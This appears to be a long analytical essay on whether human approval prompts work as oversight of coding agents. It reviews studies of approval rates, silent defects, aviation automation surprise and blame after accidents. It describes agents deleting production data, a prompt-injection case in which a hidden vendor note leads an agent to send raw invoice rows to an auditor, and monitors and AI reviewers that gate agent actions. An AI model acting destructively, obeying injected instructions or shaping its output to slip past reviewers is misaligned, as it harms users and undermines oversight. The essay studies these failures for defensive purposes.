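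In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the available checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A command to delete "orders-test-2" is much more like a silent defect than a visible failure.

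### Prompts in everyday use

Outside experiments, people approve most permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of them. By August, the figure was 97%. The increase might mean that people had become less careful, that the agent had become better at proposing sensible commands, or that a different mix of people was using it.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It may well be right, but as with doctors' overrides, a high rate alone can't prove inattention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI reviewer that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent Codex may act outside its sandbox. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. Yet it refused 90.3% of overeager actions in synthetic tests, so a reviewer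 can approve nearly everything in ordinary work and still be good at stopping bad actions.

Developers' own accounts also suggest inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

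Being careful in general didn't help much. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavier use of agents didn't account for that gap. The survey can't establish the cause, but people who follow security news may be more willing to admit to bad habits.

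Many users also turn off some approval prompts in advance. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The interpreter rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic's article doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who have written a rule, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be nearly half or about a quarter.

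In addition, 62% of users had either used the mode that turns off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Among OpenAI's own staff, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority who let Codex run every command beginning with "python", and one person whose settings always allowed Codex to launch a second copy of itself without restrictions.

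Anthropic's 13.6% applies only when a prompt appears. The share of all dangerous actions that people stop is that rate multiplied by the share of dangerous actions that produce a prompt. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, people would stop about 10% of dangerous actions, before counting any allow-rules. The real drop from 13.6% could be smaller, because some people turn prompts off only inside a sandbox where the agent can't do much damage.

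### When something has already gone wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from GitHub. Problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. In one case, Codex prompted the user to approve a dense shell script that only replaced a word in a file, and offered to stop asking about that kind of command.

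Automatic approval was thus more than twice as common in these reports as an uninformative prompt. But the counts can't show how often people miss a dangerous action, because people post when an agent wipes their drive, not when they stop it, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported alongside the 290 reports. The counts also have no separate category for people who approved a clear prompt without reading it, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. Approval was seldom the only thing that failed. The model's errors contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs its tool calls contributed to those in 218.

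Anthropic has tried to compare real sessions that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database or worse, occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

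This evidence is observational, and the gap could have causes other than the quality of approval. Auto mode was optional at the time, so users chose which group they were in. Someone working on a production system might have kept manual approval because mistakes there are more serious, and Anthropic recommends manual review for such high-stakes changes. Serious harm would then occur more often under manual approval even if people approved carefully. The bias could also run the other way, since auto mode sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

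The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose that manual approval and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, that ten in each mode led to serious harm, and that the pipeline flagged all of those. If it flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions overall, perhaps because auto mode sessions are longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode. This would produce the gap Anthropic reported even though the two modes were equally safe.

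Broad allow-rules complicate the comparison further. Auto mode ignores the broadest of them, but they stay in force under manual approval, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that users were never asked to approve. That harm would still count against manual approval as people use it, but it would be weaker evidence of how well they judge the prompts they see. Anthropic could answer most of these objections by randomly assigning the default mode to new users and counting serious harm across all their sessions.

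## What the approver does not know: automation surprise and missing context

The testers refused only 13.6% of Anthropic's planted commands, though most of what they let through was something they could have seen on the screen. The second premise is about a more careful approver, who reads every prompt and still can't tell whether to approve it. This person may misunderstand what the agent is doing or lack a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. Much of what researchers know about such misunderstandings comes from airline cockpits, where since the 1980s pilots have supervised computers that fly most of the route.

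### Automation surprise and mode error

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do what they expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace it to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it will do. Crews usually discover the gap from the aircraft's behavior rather than from their displays, for example when it flies past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they may have little time to recover.

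Most of this research concerns the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a planned path. A pilot enters a route with altitudes and speeds, or sets a single target on a panel, then selects a mode, which determines how the computer flies towards the target. The computer also changes modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or its speed drifts out of a safe range.

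A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that automation which changes modes by itself makes these errors more likely, because the pilot must track changes that nobody in the cockpit ordered. Coding agents also have modes. A user might type "go ahead and clean up", expecting a plan, when the agent is in a mode that carries out commands, or might expect an approval prompt that will never appear because they clicked "don't ask again" a week earlier.

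According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three things coincide, and all three are easy to find in the database example:

- The automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand. The engineer typed one request, and the agent chose dozens of actions.
- The user has gaps in their understanding of how the automation works. The engineer may not know that the agent calls a database idle after checking only two weeks of activity.
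- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next. The prompt shows a delete command and a name, without the reasoning that led to them.

An approval prompt holds the action until someone answers, but it can only alert people whose expectations it contradicts. Our engineer asked for a clean-up, has approved a dozen deletions and expects more, so the thirteenth doesn't look odd. The engineer is surprised only on the first of the month, when the invoicing program fails because it needed what was deleted.

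### What pilots knew about their own autopilots

Sarter and Woods studied Boeing 737-300 pilots in three ways, beginning with a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. An earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots had found that about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft still encountered surprises, and the 737 pilots gave broadly similar answers. When asked for specific incidents, the 737 pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and 38 about how the computer calculates and follows a descent.

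In one of those descents, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the crew worked out why. After they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Everything on board was working as designed, but the crew didn't realise that the out-of-date altitude in the computer mattered.

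Only 15% of the pilots returned the questionnaire, and those with a story to tell were probably keener to reply, so these reports can't show how common surprises are. Sarter and Woods therefore also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 during fifteen simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered routine operations, but pilots who could describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal take-off often had trouble working out what the throttles would do if the crew abandoned the take-off.

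For the third study, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were about to finish training on it. Sarter and Woods built the flight around the weak spots that the earlier studies had revealed, and an instructor in the other seat gave instructions and asked questions along the way. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. On seven other tasks, more than 14 of the 20 showed gaps in what they knew:

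- Just before take-off, the instructor asked how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the automatic throttles, which at that speed would push the engines back towards full power. Of the four who included it, one didn't know why it was necessary.
- Five could name both of the main mode indications that they should see during the take-off run.
- Once the aircraft had locked on to the landing path, three could recall all the ways to leave the automatic approach mode. Seven knew none. In a real flight they might need to leave it quickly to avoid another aircraft.

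During the final descent, the simulator also cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though the indicator had disappeared from the display they were looking straight at.

These are high failure rates for professionals, but Sarter and Woods chose the tasks because pilots had struggled with similar ones, so the rates are a poor guide to how often pilots fail on an ordinary flight. The pilots also described how they would abandon the take-off instead of performing it, and some argued afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand. Woods and Sarter acknowledge that most such breakdowns have no serious consequences, because pilots work around the parts of the system they don't understand.

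Boredom can't explain these results, because the pilots knew someone was testing them and had an instructor beside them and a question to answer. Experience in service made a large difference on only three of the tasks, perhaps because normal flying seldom produces the situations that expose a misunderstanding. One pilot told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots of the more advanced Airbus A320, whose automation acts more independently, also reported surprises.

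An approver has an easier job than a pilot in one respect, because the action stays paused while they think. But the 737 pilots had trained for weeks on a system whose rules stayed mostly the same. An agent has no fixed list of modes that a user could study to predict what it will do next, and it may work differently after an update.

### Too much trust or a wrong picture?

Parasuraman and Manzey would instead explain these surprises mainly as failures of attention. If automation works well for long enough, people trust it too much and stop checking it. On this account, surprise belongs with the first premise. Rankin, Woltjer and Field offer a rival account, in which people fit what they see into their current understanding until something no longer fits, and then revise that understanding. The pilot may therefore be paying attention throughout and still misunderstand the situation.

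De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tried to decide between the two explanations by surveying 200 airline pilots, recruited largely through the Dutch pilots' association. Asked about their most recent surprise, 180 pilots described one. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if too much trust were the cause, a surprise should reduce that trust, and an alarm or a colleague should often reveal the problem. But 59% said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a substantial loss. In 89% of cases the pilots had noticed the problem themselves. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the "wrong picture" account fits better.

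Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. People can only report surprises they eventually noticed, and they may prefer to remember noticing them without help. The pilots' explanations are also hard to use. In 63% of the events, they named a system malfunction as a cause. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as misunderstanding, on the grounds that certified aircraft systems rarely break. That interpretation is plausible, but it differs from what the pilots reported.

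The survey's percentages for trust and knowledge may also have different denominators. Pilots blamed too much trust in 38 cases, which de Boer and Dekker report as 12% of the 315 reasons pilots gave. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21%. De Boer and Dekker report lack of knowledge as 19%, without a count. If that is a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, and the survey no longer supports one account over the other on this point.

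Complacency and a wrong picture of the system probably both play a part. De Boer and Dekker estimate that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year. Of the surprises reported, 90% did not put the aircraft into an undesired state. The distinction matters more for deciding what to do about approval prompts. A company that suspects complacency might shorten its approvers' shifts or remind them to concentrate. But approvers who have the wrong picture of what the agent is doing could concentrate fully and still approve the deletion.

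### People who checked and still missed it

Dissanayake and colleagues studied this more directly in an experiment where 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. The researchers recorded how participants checked the code, so they could see where each attempt went wrong. Participants had to run a basic set of tests before finishing, and the instructions warned them that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code.

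Participants made 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests. In 23 attempts, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, participants tested something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They misread the evidence five times. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts.

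One task asked for code to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have seemed just as careful but revealed nothing. Participants needed some idea of what might be wrong to choose the right test. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

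Lack of effort still explains part of the result. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they caught it, though the longer time presumably includes fixing the code. Asking an agent to check itself also doesn't show much attention. The catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, depending on the defect, so the overall figure would change with a different set of tasks.

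These participants had several minutes, the complete code and a way to run tests, whereas someone answering an approval prompt typically has a few seconds and one line of text.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself reduces what the people overseeing it know. Designers automate what they can and leave people to do the rest and monitor the machine. Because operators no longer do the routine work, they lose practice and a feel for what is going on. When the automation meets a situation it can't handle, they have to solve a harder problem than usual with less practice than operators had before automation. Bainbridge concluded that such operators need more training than before, although a company may well have bought the automation hoping to need less.

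An engineer who cleaned up the cloud project by hand every month would learn much about which programs used which databases without trying to. If the engineer then spent a year approving an agent's deletions instead, that knowledge would go out of date, and a new colleague might never acquire it. Someone working by hand could also delete "orders-test-2", but they would have had more chances to come across the invoicing program first.

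Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long-term use of these systems weakens the judgement and expertise people need to supervise them. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which users will then scrutinise less.

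This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. It makes a good case that heavy use of AI can go along with weaker critical thinking, fading skills and too much reliance on the system. Some of the evidence is preliminary, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of it concerns people who handed a task to AI, and writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from deciding whether to approve a delete command.

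For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely a good deal on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study of 17 developers. Experienced developers in the study treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The study documents shortcuts people take while supervising agents, but it can't show whether the same developers would have been more careful a year earlier.

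The claim that supervising causes the decline is therefore an inference, and so is the feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call potential. They don't describe any study that tests how well the same people catch an agent's mistakes before and after months of supervising one. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects, which is a weak hint that supervising doesn't cause the decline. Programming skill did matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

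If programming skill helps people catch mistakes, then people who lose that skill should miss more of them, and Bainbridge's worry is reasonable. But testing 36 people once can't show a slow decline, and neither can the other studies of agents described here. For now, the evidence that approvers often lack the knowledge they need is much stronger than the evidence that approving caused them to lose it.

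### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

Even a skilled approver can fail if the relevant facts are not in front of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* illustrates this with a case in which every step looks fine. A user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, which lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

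The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. An approver who checks each of these will find nothing wrong. To refuse, they would have to remember the original restriction, know what the file contains and connect the two. This could also happen without an attacker, if the agent included the raw rows because it inferred that an auditor would want them.

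The paper calls this a cumulative violation, one that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. Approving actions one at a time works much better for local violations, such as a payment to a banned recipient, because the approver can see the violation in the request itself.

To make the history usable, the researchers built a monitor that records which data went into each file. The rule is simple. If the agent writes a new file *z* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then the recorded ancestry *L* of the new file includes the ancestry of every input:

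*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The file report.csv has "raw invoice rows" in its ancestry, whatever the agent calls it. The rule is cautious, since an input counts even if the agent copied nothing from it. The monitor records what the agent did and never relies on the agent's description of its work. The same record can drive a gate that blocks actions without asking anyone, and the researchers also used it to write a better prompt.

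### How much a better prompt helps

Software might make approval more reliable by giving approvers the context they lack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests this idea with 80 volunteers, who each saw one of four prompts and made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's rules. The plainest prompt briefly described the action. Another added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The last used the same facts as the log to show the action's consequences, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It left the approver to decide whether that was allowed.

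| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

From the top row to the bottom, approvals of unsafe actions fell by about 31 percentage points and approvals of harmless actions by about 6. The fuller prompts helped people tell unsafe actions from harmless ones, because people who had only become more suspicious would also have refused many more harmless actions. The reply is right to that extent, and the short descriptions that many agents still show are hard to defend.

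Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It's less clear that assembling those facts into a statement added anything. After adjustment for differences such as task length, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which includes no effect. Twenty people per prompt were too few to detect a modest benefit reliably. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log.

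The statement did not help when an action was unsafe because of a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. A single sentence may leave out too much of the chain.

Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times, 100 decisions take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the statement of consequences, which participants also rated as considerably more demanding. The extra effort is manageable for an approver who sees four prompts a day, but a developer who gets dozens per task may stop reading them and lose the benefit of the added text.

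The balance looks worse when danger is rare. Suppose an approver answers 1,000 prompts, ten of them for unsafe actions, and performs exactly as well as the participants did:

| | Short description | Statement of consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Harmless actions refused | 83 | 140 |
| Total time | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

The better prompt stops about three more unsafe actions, but it takes nearly five more hours and leads to almost sixty more unnecessary refusals. That would be well worth it if one of the three was the deletion of a production database, but not if they were all trivial. In practice, people would probably miss more unsafe actions than this, because half of the actions in the study were unsafe and people find rare targets harder to spot.

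The study also assumed that the statement on the screen was correct. In a separate test without human participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. An approver who had come to rely on the statement might be less likely to catch a violation it left out.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary study of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows the user a trace of its steps. Twelve people used it for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the users noticed.

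The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart of the agent's steps did worst. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, compared with 65% with a list of requirements and the agent's assumptions. These figures are only suggestive, because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable.

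The final interface built on that list and linked each item to the evidence. Another 12 people judged finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for some tasks and the new one for others. When they spotted a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. When people missed an error, they were also more confident in their mistake with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

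With so few participants, the intervals are wide. The one for speed is consistent with no effect, and the one for false confidence only just excludes it. Participants were also reviewing finished answers, which is a slower task than approving an action. The false confidence probably arose because the new interface took its information from the agent's own account, so when the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. In the other study, the statement of consequences came from a record that the agent couldn't influence, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the statement than with the log. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter, but they suggest that the source of a summary matters at least as much as its layout.

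Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough. They point out that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or lead the user to settle on an opinion too early. They add that no interface can make up for an approver who doesn't know the subject or has been answering prompts for hours.

A prompt also can't display a fact that the software never collected. In the auditor's case, the agent's history contained everything the approver needed, so a good record could bring it together. But the history of the database clean-up contains nothing about invoicing. A complete log would show that the agent had checked two weeks of activity and found no connections, which might make the engineer more comfortable approving the deletion. To put the missing fact in the prompt, the builder would have to know beforehand that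 two weeks is too short a period to check. A builder who knew that could have the agent look further back before it proposed the deletion.

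## How the approver comes to take the blame

After the database disappears, the company's log contains one line anybody can understand, with the engineer's name, a time and the word "approved". The two-week activity check, the broad credentials and the misleading name also contributed, but someone has to investigate to find them. The third premise is that approval draws blame to the approver without giving them matching control. Most of the evidence comes from accidents with older automation that didn't involve approval prompts, so it applies only partly to this case.

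### What a moral crumple zone is

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish traces the problem to how a system divides control. It can arise by accident as well as by intent, so unlike scapegoating, it doesn't require anyone to pick a victim. Her clearest example is autopilot certification. Under the rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Approval prompts could easily have the same effect, because software that shows a prompt, waits and carries out the answer has met its specification,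 and any mistake looks like the approver's.

Elish also mentions that operators tend to become "liability sponges", who take on liability that nobody else has clearly accepted. The term "moral crumple zone" covers both this shift of liability and people's continued belief that the technology is sound.

Some operators do deserve a good deal of blame, though even they can be given too much. The term fits only when the blame exceeds the control they had. To judge a case, it helps to ask whether an attentive, competent person with the same information and time would have prevented the harm, and whether the people who made the important earlier decisions received a fitting share of the blame.

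### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. As Elish recounts it, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water to the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a pressure relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes should have replaced it, but someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

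The operators in the control room could not see most of this. No indicator showed the position of the closed valves. The cooling water had no direct gauge either, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Believing the system had too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

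Earlier decisions by managers and designers had led to much of this. The pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and management had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Workers had been told to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had expected the automatic system to need little human supervision, and had built a control room that showed little about the state of the plant.

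A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found systemic problems and recommended much more attention to how people and machines work together, but its report also said that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* had already blamed it primarily on human error. Twenty years later, a journalist in a television documentary still argued that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

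He may well have been right about the pumps. The operators' action helped cause the meltdown, but they acted on a false reading that a more attentive crew would also have had. An engineer who approves the deletion of "orders-test-2" is in a similar position. Elish's evidence here concerns public opinion, though, and she doesn't report that anyone punished the operators.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the crew never regained control. The aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the probes iced over.

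The crew had some of the information they needed. They noticed that the speed readings had gone, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Lowering the nose early enough would have saved the aircraft. Neither copilot mentioned the warning or started the procedure for unreliable airspeed. However, no message on their displays explained that the speed sensors disagreed. The stall warning also became badly misleading later, because at very low speeds the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

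Both companies had known about the icing and had decided to replace that model of probe. The first Air France aircraft to get new probes received them on 30 May, two days before the crash. The copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, or following the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

The French investigators' final report, published in 2012, listed problems with displays, training and feedback from earlier incidents as well as the crew's mistakes. According to Elish, American news coverage focused on the pilots. She treats the crash as a second example of a moral crumple zone.

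The courts took much longer. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but another court sent it to trial. In April 2023, a trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found imprudent errors but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

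The court's summary of the faults, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four by Airbus:

- It chose not to display a general message explaining the fault in its first seconds, which would have helped the crew react correctly.
- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall.
- It classed the probe failure as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft.
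- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew.

Air France had trained its pilots inadequately for this failure and had made too little use of reports from crews who experienced it in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The list of faults more cautiously describes each company's negligence as an indirect but certain contribution to the crash. That account seems better, since the pilots' inputs did put the aircraft into the stall. The French pilots' union welcomed the verdict in SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

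For now, the case is both an example and a counterexample. Early coverage centred on the pilots, but almost seventeen years later a court convicted the manufacturer and the airline. The case may not be over. Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court in *AF447 Flight* (2026) and pointed out that the verdict contradicts the earlier decisions. Air France also said it would appeal.

### The Tempe test car

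On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

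This operator had a better chance of preventing her accident than the control room operators at Three Mile Island had of preventing theirs. Nothing blocked her view, street lights lit the road, and investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react. But she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

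The car gave the operator almost no help. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It classified the situation as an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator, so the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

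Uber had also removed several other safeguards:

- The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving tests because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.
- About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
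- A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. She had driven this route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received an award for her performance.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a website about human factors, calls this division surprising because the NTSB accepts that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. The criticism is fair, although the NTSB does not formally assign fault in its reports, and it described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency in one of its findings.

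Elish notes that within days of the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not to blame and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

She deserved some of that blame, since she knew the rule against using a phone and could have prevented the death by following it. But she was treated unfairly compared with Uber, which faced no criminal charge even though it had decided to depend on one person's attention and had a camera that would have shown how poor that attention was. With many approvals, the approver and the company would both be at fault in the same way. Someone who approves a command that plainly wipes a home directory is careless, but so is the company that sent them two hundred prompts that day.

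Because the action waits for an answer, approvers have less excuse for a mistake than any of these operators when the prompt clearly describes the danger. When it doesn't, they have time to think but lack the information they need to judge the action.

### When people blame the machine

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect sequence, the machine released radiation but displayed an error message suggesting it hadn't, so the technician gave another dose. The *New York Times* called it a computer mistake, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer.

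Elish gives two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain. With an approval prompt, by contrast, the record of who clicked yes is available within minutes, and because the prompt described the action, the approver appears to have known what would happen.

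Experiments on blame also have mixed results. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of the two had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made errors, people blamed the machine less.

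A bad approval usually belongs in the second group, because the agent proposed something harmful and the person failed to stop it. If the result carries over, outsiders would see the agent's error as smaller because a person also made one. It may not carry over, because the participants read short stories about cars and had no accident report to consult. The finding for single errors also suggests a limit to the third premise. If the agent had deleted the database without asking anybody, people might well have blamed it.

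### Amazon and the Kiro outage

A dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, gives some idea of how a company talks about blame when an agent is involved. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro was responsible, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers both accounts:

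| | *Financial Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption to an AWS system | One service, which tracks customers' cloud costs, in one of 39 regions |
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment | A role had misconfigured access controls |
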